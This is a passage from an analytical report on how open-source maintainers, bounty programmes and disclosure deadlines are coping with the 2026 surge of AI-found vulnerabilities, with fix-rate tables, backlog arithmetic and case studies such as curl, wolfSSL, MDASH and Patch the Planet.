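Liu and colleagues tested their own advice by submitting 53 reports of AI-found bugs. Before each submission, the submitter reran the reproducer on the latest version of the software, and colleagues checked that the test used the software properly. The submitter then answered the maintainers' questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the bugs, rejected 2 and had not decided on the rest. These bugs came from fuzzing, which produces a crash that others can repeat, so they were easier to prove than bugs suspected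 from reading code. Still, the result suggests that maintainers will act on AI findings when someone else has checked them first.

### Burnout in large projects

In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, burnout was the top concern about AI-assisted work in large projects. Respondents from small projects worried more about code quality. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors considered nearly a third of the code changes they received to be low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects.

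Large projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though they have more reviewers.

The survey covers proposed code changes, not the burden of vulnerability reports, and curl has seen no comparable surge in code changes. The estimates also count bad work and AI-generated work together, though some of the AI-generated work may be good. Most maintainers surveyed accept some use of AI. Three in four use it to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic, and only one project in ten bans AI-assisted contributions.

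### Maintainers who search their own code with AI

Stenberg is one of the clearest supporters of AI tools for finding bugs. In the autumn of 2025, while curl was receiving many invented reports through HackerOne, his team worked through 809 possible problems that ZeroPath and Aisle had found with AI. The team fixed the roughly 15% that were real, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025. By May 2026, such tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. AI systems also review proposed code changes alongside human reviewers and catch some bugs before the changes are merged.

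Even with 85% false leads, the list was easier for the maintainers to handle than the reports that drove curl to end its bounty, because everything was in one place, came from people they knew, and could be worked through at their own pace. Aisle's staff also helped with the repairs and have contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Over about a year they found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. But even good partners add to the maintainers' workload, as curl's team discovered in September.

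wolfSSL, Stenberg's employer, has gone further in searching its own code. The company built a scanner called Fenrir because it expected attackers to search the code with AI if it did not, as wolfSSL's *Fenrir* explains. Fenrir and a second tool, Skoll, now check new code before its release.

Vulnerabilities in wolfSSL's published code still increased. One release in late 2025 came with 8 CVE records, and the next two, in spring 2026, came with 15 and 22. Of those 22, 11 were rated high or critical. wolfSSL says Anthropic's Mythos Preview also found flaws that led to 8 CVE records, so wolfSSL's own tools had not caught everything.

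But wolfSSL reports that it kept up with repairs, maintaining its usual average of 36 hours from report to fix during a month of intense reporting. It also says it received far fewer reports than other projects because it had already been scanning its own code. These figures come from the company itself, which sells the software. It also has paid staff, and a volunteer project can't make up for lacking them by installing a scanner.

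In spring 2026, wolfSSL saw the rate of bug discovery in its code start to fall, and expected AI tools to catch more bugs before release. In an October talk, Stenberg still listed wolfSSL among the projects struggling with security reports.

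## How many reported vulnerabilities get fixed, and what decides it?

By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. Some other programmes have fix rates above 90%, but they send far fewer reports, often to organisations with paid security staff. A report seems more likely to lead to a fix if the sender has done much of the work and the recipient has time to do the rest, but published figures rarely separate these two causes.

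### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source code from discovery to patch. The update of 2 November covers a year of searching by Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside security firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 |
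| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most candidates have not yet been checked. The security firms had reviewed about a sixth of the total, and at least 28,000 had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer.

A second queue forms after the review. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that somebody had already reported. Anthropic also has many confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report.

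The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers may fix a smaller share. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if the bug was already known, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside what the project tries to protect against. The difference can be large, as at curl, where most of the OSS Scanner's findings were real bugs but few were vulnerabilities.

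Maintainers had replied to 71% of Anthropic's reports, but at least 3,000 of the reports they had acknowledged still had no patch.

### Why the backlog grows

On 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings, and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 more reports a day, and maintainers patched about 3 a day. If $a$ reports arrive each day and people fix $f$ of them, then after $t$ days a backlog that began at $B_0$ has become

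$$B_t = B_0 + (a - f)\,t$$

In this case the backlog grew from 1,499 unpatched reports to 4,458. To keep it level, maintainers would have had to patch between six and seven times as fast. The equation has no term for report quality. A backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than people fix them, even if every report is excellent, so better reports help only if they make fixing faster.

Maintainers did not patch faster as the reports accumulated. They averaged 3.4 patches a day from 22 May to Anthropic's update of 26 August, and 3.1 a day from then until November, as we would expect if their available time limits how fast they patch. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the average rate would have needed nearly four years to clear the remaining reports.

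Anthropic's models found about 91 candidate vulnerabilities a day between May and November, more than four times as many as the company reported.

Not all of the 4,458 unpatched reports are open vulnerabilities. Some of the unchecked ones are probably false alarms, and others describe bugs that maintainers may never choose to fix.

As Anthropic points out, the number of patches also lags behind the number of reports because patches take a long time to create. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that just under 10% of 26,153 findings, or about 2,560, had reached a maintainer by late August, so roughly half of the reports in the November total were less than ten weeks old.

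But this delay cannot explain the whole backlog. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 findings Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those findings would still have had no patch more than five months later.

### Problems with the published counts

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and has compared Anthropic's totals with Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first, each entry contains little more than a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding's details. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw, and anyone can check that the details match the hash.

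The published totals have often differed from the counts in Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure ledger. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found only 27 fixed vulnerabilities in the ledger, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. Anthropic had also not published details of ten findings that were past its 90-day deadline. After the August update, the ledger listed 202 fixed findings, while the dashboard showed 421.

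Garrity also doubted the high confirmation rate, because the ledger then had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. Not all of these were mistakes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because editing creates a new hash and a new entry. But in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated its other findings, which partly supports Garrity's doubts.

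Claude also rated vulnerabilities as more severe than maintainers did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so a project that relied on Claude's ratings would have treated nearly all of them as urgent.

Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is one drawback of holding findings back for review, since the maintainer then has to read a report about a flaw that is already fixed. Anthropic's count of patches should exclude these cases, because it includes only patches that came after the report.

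These discrepancies make the exact totals uncertain, but they don't explain the low fix rate. The 12% figure already uses the dashboard's patch count, which was about twice the ledger's in August.

### Bulk and curated reports

Lbath and colleagues collected fix rates from eight other programmes, which provide a comparison. Two of them, Google's OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, are automated services that predate AI bug-finders. OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes open-source projects that have signed up for it, and syzbot reports crashes in the Linux kernel. Another is FuzzingBrain, a smaller AI effort that reported 62 flaws in 26 projects.

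| Programme | How it reports | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2021, within 90 days | Built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019 to 2023, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, checked by a firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
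| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent without a firm's check | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Recipients fixed 58% to 94% of curated reports and 5% to 26% of bulk ones. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to curation, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. For example, many of Project Zero's recipients are companies with paid staff, and its deadlines give them a strong reason to act. XBOW's total includes many invalid reports, which gave recipients nothing to fix.

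The division into bulk and curated reports is also debatable. Anthropic's reports and Patch the Planet, a programme by OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits, both count as bulk because of their size. But security firms checked more than a third of Anthropic's reports, and engineers in Patch the Planet check the findings and write many of the patches. If both moved to the curated group, the bottom of that group's range would fall from 58% to 24%.

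OSS-Fuzz sent almost 24,000 automated reports, and projects fixed 71% of them within 90 days. Fix rates can therefore be high even when there are many reports, at least when projects have asked for the service and made it part of their routine.

Comparing Anthropic's two routes is more informative because the company, models and period are the same. Maintainers fixed 25% of the reports that a firm had checked and 5% of the unchecked ones. Anthropic had sent about a third of the unchecked reports by late May, compared with a quarter of the checked ones, so the unchecked reports were not newer on the whole. False alarms are also unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, since the firms confirm 94% of what they review.

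Checking probably helps, but other factors may explain some of the gap. Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws when it sends findings for review, and maintainers may fix those first anyway. Some of the unchecked reports went to projects that had asked for them, and those projects may have received long lists to work through.

Who receives a report affects whether the flaw gets fixed, even when the sender is the same. FuzzingBrain's page shows that all three flaws it reported in Apache Avro, a tool for storing and exchanging data, were fixed, as were both in the directory server OpenLDAP. All five in BlueZ, which handles Bluetooth on Linux, were still pending. These numbers are tiny, but FuzzingBrain's methods alone can't easily explain the difference.

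Trust may be part of the explanation. A maintainer who doesn't trust the sender of a report has to repeat the sender's checks, so even a careful report saves little time. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former lead of the Go programming language's security team, argues that outsiders cannot contribute much to triage unless the project already trusts them. He considers a project's security inbox about as unreliable as the raw output of an AI model.

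### The MDASH pilot: 99 reports from thousands of findings

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried sending far fewer reports. In a pilot of Codename MDASH, Microsoft's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws and worked out how to fix them before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checking took about two days per project, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

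By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, more than twice the rate of the best bulk programme in the table. But they had released only 14 of those fixes, covering 14% of the flaws. Roi Nisimi described this kind of gap between fix and release to Bressers.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on the fix. At that rate, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects at least 1,000 hours to read. The pilot moved most of that work to Microsoft, but maintainers still had to make the repairs, which a maintainer of Netty, a networking library, called the real difficulty.

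GitHub's fund for open-source security had supported all six projects, so they may have been better prepared than most. Expanding the approach would also be slow. At two days per project, the same team would need about six years to cover the 680 projects that Anthropic has reported vulnerabilities to.

Microsoft had similar results with a much larger project. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how researchers used MDASH to send 59 reports to the kernel's developers, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE records. If each fix belongs to a different report, 64% of the reports led to a fix, compared with 26% of syzbot's kernel reports within 90 days. The researchers had also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, which is strong evidence that a flaw matters and something typical automated crash reports lack. But the two rates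 come from different years, and syzbot's reports may include many minor bugs.

### Patch the Planet: sending engineers as well as reports

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help projects fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. An engineer spends a week on each project, searching the code with OpenAI's models, checking what they find and writing patches. In the first week, the team worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers accepted 37, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

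Some projects needed little help fixing reported vulnerabilities. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and merged fixes for eight privately reported flaws within hours.

As the programme grew, repairs fell behind. Trail of Bits later gave these totals for 72 codebases:

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch waiting for the maintainer | 207 | 10% |
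| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Far more issues were waiting for someone to write a patch than for a maintainer to accept one. Even a programme set up to fix bugs, with its own engineers, finds them faster than people can fix them. The imbalance is probably smaller than it looks, because the total includes reports the team closed during triage, which need no patch.

Projects have about 29 issues each on average, but some have far more. The public list has over a hundred entries for Scapy, a tool for building and analysing network traffic. One maintainer in the programme praised the findings but expected to need "a while to get through them all".

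Trail of Bits also publishes comments from maintainers who say the reports were accurate and the patches needed only small changes. The company chose which comments to publish, so they don't show how typical these experiences are.

A fix rate doesn't measure all of the programme's benefits. The engineers also leave behind tests, fuzzing tools and automatic checks that can catch later mistakes, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Trail of Bits thinks these may be worth more than the individual fixes.

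The team's experience also suggests that projects can help reduce bad reports themselves. Simple AI tools can remove duplicates fairly easily by comparing new reports with open ones. False alarms and exaggerated severity are harder to deal with, because without guidance the models tend to rate everything critical. The most helpful measure was a document in which the project explains what it protects against and how it judges severity, along with a file telling AI tools to read it. This greatly reduced false alarms for PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects. Writing the document takes maintainers some time, but only once, and it works only if the people running the AI tools use it.

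### Can AI write the missing patches?

If the shortage is of patches, AI systems could write more. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of code for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems found 86% of the flaws and patched 68% of those they found, at an average cost of $152 per task, according to *DRISHTI*, a study of flaws in mobile-network software (Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran, 2026).

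The organisers knew which flaws they had planted, and no maintainer had to accept the patches. There is less evidence from real projects, but it is encouraging. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers merged all the patches submitted by PortGPT, an AI agent that adapts existing fixes to older versions. Adapting a fix is easier than writing a new one, because the agent starts with a fix that works.

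Maintainers had merged 69% of the patches in Patch the Planet, and the other 31% were still open, so the final share could be higher. But the project paired AI tools with expert engineers, and the published totals don't separate their patches from those that maintainers wrote themselves. AI patches may do worse when the sender is less involved, as the OSS Scanner's often did at curl.

An accepted patch can still be wrong. Suppose a program miscalculates the length of a message and crashes when it uses that length elsewhere. The proper repair is to correct the calculation, but an AI system may instead add a check just before the point where the program crashes. The program then no longer crashes on the test input, but the wrong length can still cause harm wherever else it is used.

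Automatic tests often miss patches that treat only the symptom, because they mainly check whether the original crash has gone. Ramachandran and colleagues describe a comparison of two AI repair systems on 178 vulnerabilities in 30 projects. The two systems' patches passed the tests about equally often, but expert reviewers preferred one system's patches 63.6% of the time. The reviewers saw that many of the patches that passed the tests had treated only the symptom.

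A second AI system can check the first one's patches, but not yet reliably enough to replace a person. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading on 85% of patches. In another test, an AI model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities with its patches. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for AI patches with human review as moderate.

People also ship incomplete fixes, so the fair comparison is with ordinary human-written fixes. Ramachandran and colleagues examined a released fix for a crash in free5GC, an open-source program for running 5G mobile networks. The fix stopped the crash, but two coding errors kept an extra safety check from ever running.

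They had made a different mistake themselves in an early review of free5GC, when they reported and patched only one place where an attacker could make the program reserve too much memory. The program still misbehaved under stress, and they found the same pattern in 45 places in the same library. Counting the first patch as a fixed vulnerability would have been accurate but misleading, because the same flaw remained elsewhere in the library.

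Copied code spreads this problem across projects. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes an automated system that searched GitHub for one flawed piece of code and found vulnerable versions in 1,756 projects. The system confirmed the flaw by exploiting it, had GPT-4 write a patch and reported the result to the maintainers. A single upstream fix could not repair all the copies, so someone in each project still had to review and release the patch.

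## What is left for outside security researchers to do?

Many more people found vulnerabilities in 2026 than in 2025, but each new finding was less useful to the recipient. Two bounty programmes for open-source code stopped taking reports, and Google cut some of its Chrome rewards to a tenth of their previous amount. Outside researchers are still needed to prove and fix flaws, and to examine products whose makers don't look for flaws themselves.

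### What researchers offered in exchange for credit and money

When Filippo Valsorda led the Go language's security team, he taught new members that most feedback on an open-source project is a gift that maintainers may ignore, but that vulnerability reports are an exception. The reporter told the project something it didn't know and kept the flaw secret until a fix was ready. In return, Valsorda writes, the team owed the reporter a quick reply, an investigation and public credit.

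Researchers also put pressure on vendors that would rather not hear about flaws in their products. Vendors often used to answer reports with legal threats. If a vendor does nothing about a report, the researcher can go public. Mosk notes that researchers can get a CVE number from an independent issuer and publish the flaw without the vendor's cooperation.

Bounties added money to the exchange. Sophos, a security company, dates the first recognisable scheme to 1995, when Netscape invited researchers to look for vulnerabilities in a test version of its browser. A bounty pays for results, so the researcher bears the cost of a search that finds nothing. Most programmes also pay only the first person to report a flaw. The expected earnings from a search are therefore

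$$E = p\,q\,b - c$$

where $p$ is the chance of finding a valid flaw, $q$ the chance of being the first to report it, $b$ the bounty and $c$ the cost of the search. AI tools raise $p$ and lower $c$. But they do the same for everyone else who is searching, including the vendor, and that lowers $q$.

Few outside researchers could make a living from finding vulnerabilities even before the AI tools. Mosk's data cover 18,650 researchers from January 2024 to October 2026, and the average researcher was credited with a vulnerability in only 6% of months.

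### Established researchers moved to other companies' code

Mosk studied 13 firms because they had early access to Mythos Preview. These firms were now competing with the outside researchers who searched their products for vulnerabilities. To see how those researchers responded, he followed 7,237 people and teams credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024, and compared them by how much of their work that year had been on the 13 firms' code.

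After the launch of Project Glasswing, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there than researchers who had not worked on it, after allowing for earlier differences. But they reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were as likely as before to have a credited vulnerability in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to other code rather than leaving the market.

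The changes are small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on the 13 firms' products, the drop is about one fewer vulnerability per researcher in those products every two years. The increase in other products was from a starting rate of about one vulnerability per researcher every four years.

The 57% is also a relative figure. After the launch, members of the 2024 group found or helped find roughly twice as many vulnerabilities in the 13 firms' products as before, while the number found only by newcomers quadrupled. The specialists therefore fell behind other outsiders as well as the firms' own teams. Mosk attributes their move to competition from the firms' AI-assisted search, but competition from newcomers may also have contributed.

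Some of the decline may have started before the launch. People chosen because they found many flaws in certain products in one year tend to find fewer there later anyway. Mosk left a gap between the year he used to classify researchers and the launch, but the specialists' numbers were still falling slowly during 2025.

If researchers really have moved to companies that had no access to Mythos Preview, those companies benefit, because experienced people are now searching their code. However, the researchers' reports of memory errors, which AI systems find most easily, rose about as much as their reports of other flaws, so they did not shift towards flaws that AI finds less easily.

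### Thousands of new finders

CVE records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The number of finders grew faster than the number of records that name one, so the average finder was credited in about a fifth fewer records than a year earlier.

First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 until then. Lbath and colleagues infer that AI systems have opened this work to people without an established record. A first credit doesn't prove that someone is a beginner, and fewer than half of the records name a finder, but both were also true in earlier years, when the share was falling.

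When more people look for the same flaws, each is less likely to find one first. A programme can also pay less and still receive reports, as curl did after it ended its bounty. Researchers who only run a public model over popular code will probably earn less per flaw, though they may find more.

The effect on quality is harder to judge. The new finders have found real vulnerabilities, but the CVE list leaves out the reports that projects rejected. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites company figures for March 2026, when HackerOne received 46,947 reports, 76% more than a year earlier. About a quarter were valid and exploitable. A sender's reputation used to help reviewers sort reports, but first-time reporters don't have one.

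### Why some bounty programmes paused and others changed

In 2026 HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. The programme, which HackerOne runs with money from software companies, had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software. About 80% went to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne is reconsidering the programme's structure and incentives, and is still reviewing and paying for reports it received before the pause.

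The pause also ended payments at projects that relied on this money. Node.js, which had offered rewards through the programme since 2016, stopped paying because it has no budget of its own for them.

In March, Google's open-source programme began to require stronger proof for some reports, because many AI-generated ones described impossible ways to trigger a bug, or bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). In October it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in Google's open-source products. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that automated submissions had risen sharply and that Google considered many of them invalid.

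Google's bug bounty pause lasts until the end of 2026, and the company expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*. Google had offered between $500 and $7,500 for the affected flaws in its most important projects.

Better screening could solve Google's problem, but it would do little for the projects in the Internet Bug Bounty, which would still have more real flaws than they could fix. Google's programme paused about six months after it began requiring proof, which suggests that the requirement is not enough. GitHub's bounty has a similar requirement, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of its effect at either company.

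Google is moving reward money for its own products towards harder work. SecurityWeek reports that some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were, but a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* gives the top reward for Pixel phones as $1.5 million. To earn that reward, a researcher must take lasting control of a phone, including its security chip, without the owner doing anything.

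In an announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google says it now gives priority to flaws that automated tools struggle to find. It adds that AI has made it much easier to explain a bug's cause, suggest a fix and find similar bugs, much of which researchers used to do themselves. Google still expects to pay out more in 2026 than the previous year's record total, so there may be more money for experts who can build complete attacks and less for people who send in single bugs.

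Sophos has kept its own bug bounty open and regards it as a live test of whether its staff can check and fix flaws fast enough. That makes sense for a company with a paid security team, but a volunteer project has little use for such a test.

### Are vulnerability reports still special?

In June 2026 Valsorda argued that projects no longer have to give vulnerability reports special treatment. He wrote that AI models are as good as almost any security researcher and that maintainers and attackers can run them too, so an outsider's insight is no longer scarce. Keeping a report secret also does less good, because an attacker can find the same flaw without reading it.

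Valsorda thinks the scarce resource is now the time to work out which suspected flaws are real. Maintainers may protect users better by running the models themselves, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones than by answering every report. He had recently said that curl went too far when it closed its reporting form for a month, but by the time he wrote the essay, he could no longer think of an argument that answering reports was the best use of a maintainer's time.

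He admitted that not everyone could run the best models yet, but predicted that open models would catch up in one to three months. GLM-5.3 came out in August, within that range. Lbath and colleagues report that widely available tools can also be very accurate. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial AI agent that anyone can sign up for. On one company's production code, 94.5% of the reports from a system using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct.

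But two accurate tools can still find different flaws. The 13 firms with early access are a good test of Valsorda's claim, because they had a stronger model than outsiders did and knew their own code. If everyone who runs a model gets the same results, outsiders should have had little left to find in these firms' code.

Outsiders found more of the vulnerabilities that these firms published after the launch than the firms' own teams did, even if the teams are credited with those that were probably found internally. Some outside reports may have arrived before the firms scanned the affected code, but outsiders were still reporting many vulnerabilities that the firms had not found first.

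Valsorda is more convincing about how useful a report is to a maintainer who already has a long list of unchecked findings. Another suspected flaw is of little use to that maintainer, even if nobody else has found it. A report with proof and a fix is more useful because it saves the maintainer time.

### Vendors that do not look

Valsorda's argument also assumes that the owners of code will scan it with AI models. Some will not, because they lack staff, no longer sell the product or would rather not know about its flaws.

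Products from Chinese firms show how much the public can depend on outsiders to disclose vulnerabilities. In the six months after the Glasswing launch, independent issuers published an average of 123 vulnerabilities a month in these products, about twice as many as the vendors did. The monthly number credited to independent researchers rose from 113 before the launch to 142 after it. Many of the flaws attackers exploit in these products are in routers and cameras, which the attackers combine into large networks of infected devices.

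These figures don't prove that the vendors aren't looking for flaws, because Chinese law also restricts what they publish. But without outside researchers, customers would know about far fewer of these flaws.

Outsiders can also notice when a fix never reached customers. Roi Nisimi found thousands of fixes missing from released versions of open-source software. The maintainers had already repaired the code, so scanning its latest version for flaws would not have revealed the problem.

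### Design flaws and judgement

People may keep an advantage over AI systems in finding design flaws, such as a missing permission check or a weak login process. These flaws don't make a program crash, so an AI system cannot confirm them with a simple test and has to understand what the program is supposed to do.

Mosk's results give little support to the idea that design flaws are a safe speciality for human researchers. The firms with early access roughly doubled their disclosures of complex weaknesses relative to the Chinese firms, nearly the same increase as for flaws that a machine can verify. However, his data do not show whether AI or people found these weaknesses.

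The evidence of a human advantage is better for the hardest attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's top-grade challenges, and Google still offers very large sums for complete attacks on its phones and browser. But few researchers can do such work, and the models are improving quickly.

Deciding whether a bug matters in practice also takes judgement, but maintainers usually know more than outsiders about how people use their software. Stenberg finds human reporters bad at judging which bugs matter too. Researchers who work with one project for a long time can learn what its maintainers consider a vulnerability and earn their trust, as Aisle's staff did at curl.

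Careful checking can make up for some of this lack of inside knowledge. Maintainers confirmed 70% of the bugs that Liu and colleagues checked before reporting, compared with 25.5% in the wider data, although the checked bugs were also easier to prove than most.

### Checking and repairing what AI finds

AI developers now hire researchers to check their models' findings. Six security firms do this for Anthropic and also notify the maintainers. There is plenty of work because the backlog of unchecked findings is large.

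Checking reports for an hourly fee gives a steadier income than bounties, because the developer pays even for time spent on false alarms, whereas a bounty researcher earns nothing from a failed search. But the checking jobs go to firms. About 70% of the researchers in Mosk's data are individuals with no stated affiliation, who would have to join or start a firm to get this work. The firms also have a conflict of interest, because they grade the work of the company that hires them. Maintainers' own verdicts provide some check on this.

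People may not be needed to validate findings for long, because few findings turn out to be false and the best AI systems can validate vulnerabilities about as reliably as experts. People may then be more useful for correcting severity ratings and spotting duplicates.

Fixing flaws looks like more durable work than finding them, because it is in shorter supply. Lbath and colleagues advise people who use AI to report only flaws they have confirmed, and to include a proposed fix with each one. They also suggest that bounty programmes pay more for reviews, patches and copying fixes to older versions than for finding more flaws. They haven't tested this advice. Paying more for repair would reverse the split at the Internet Bug Bounty, where four fifths of the money went to discovery.

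Writing fixes for other people's code takes longer than reporting bugs, and maintainers may reject or rewrite a patch. If a bounty pays only for finding a flaw, a researcher who also fixes it does that extra work unpaid. Google now asks for suggested fixes as part of a good report, which may help maintainers but gives researchers more work for the same reward.

### Proof is becoming harder for individuals to produce

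The people who run bounty programmes want stronger proof, and the strongest proof of a serious flaw is a working exploit. But the developers of the best models restrict help with building exploits, and individuals can't apply for the access tiers that allow it.

A researcher working alone can build the exploit by hand, join an organisation or use an open-weight model. The last option is increasingly practical. In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 built browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Tenzai that the top-ranked research operation in HackerOne's vulnerability disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing, ran on an open-weight model. The restrictions make independent researchers' work slower and less convenient, but don't prevent it.

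The checks that developers run before giving access don't help maintainers much either. They establish who someone is and what work they do, but a verified researcher can still send a careless report. A maintainer would learn more from the share of a researcher's earlier reports that were correct. Lbath and colleagues similarly ask finders to publish how many targets and reports each of their results comes from.

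Relying on track records would disadvantage newcomers, who now receive most of the credits for published vulnerabilities. Using a reproducer as the test is fairer because first-time reporters can supply one too, provided they have run it.

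## How long should a vulnerability stay secret?

Researchers who report a vulnerability have commonly given the software's vendor or maintainer 90 days to release a fix before they publish the details. In November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero announced that they would shorten this to 30 days, Anthropic in January 2027 for serious flaws and Project Zero in 2028 for all flaws. AI has made it harder to keep a flaw secret for 90 days. But a shorter deadline protects users only if the fix also comes sooner, and many maintainers and vendors take far longer than 30 days to fix flaws.

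### What a shorter embargo gains and costs

A longer embargo gives the owner of the code more time to write and test a fix, but it also leaves users exposed for longer to anyone who finds the same flaw independently. If people rediscover a share $r$ of secret flaws each year, at a steady pace, the chance that somebody rediscovers a given flaw within $t$ days is

$$P(t) = 1 - (1 - r)^{t/365}$$

The 5.7% estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite comes from a 2017 report by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic says that rediscovery is rising as models improve, but it has not given a figure. The other two rates in this table are therefore illustrative and not measurements:

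| Embargo | 5.7% a year (RAND, 2017) | 50% a year (illustrative) | 90% a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 6% | 17% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 8% | 25% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 11% | 32% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 16% | 43% |

At RAND's rediscovery rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk that someone else finds the flaw during the embargo by less than one percentage point. If the rate were 90% a year, the same cut would lower the risk by 26 points. Some rediscoveries are harmless, because the second finder may be another researcher who also reports the flaw.

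The table assumes the fix is ready when the embargo ends. If the fix takes 90 days regardless of the deadline, a 30-day deadline leaves the flaw public and unfixed for 60 days.

Suppose that every fix would take 90 days under the old deadline. The 30-day deadline gets a share $s$ of them finished by day 30, and the rest are late. At the 90% rate, the share of flaws that outsiders learn about before the fix is then

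$$0.17\,s + (1 - s)$$

This is lower than the old 43% only if $s$ is more than about two thirds. At RAND's rate, 99% of fixes would have to arrive on time.

The calculation is crude. It treats a flaw known to one stranger the same as a published one, which understates the danger of publication. It also ignores that publication lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected feature. Still, fixing two thirds within 30 days would be a big change for vendors in the Zero Day Initiative, whose median fix has taken more than three months since 2016.

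### The deadlines announced in November

From 2021 Project Zero followed a "90 + 30" rule. Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they met the deadline, Project Zero allowed users another 30 days to install the fix. In 2025 it also began publicly naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Tim Willis of Project Zero explained that a component's supplier often has a fix long before the companies that use the component pick it up. With early notice, those companies would know to watch for the fix.

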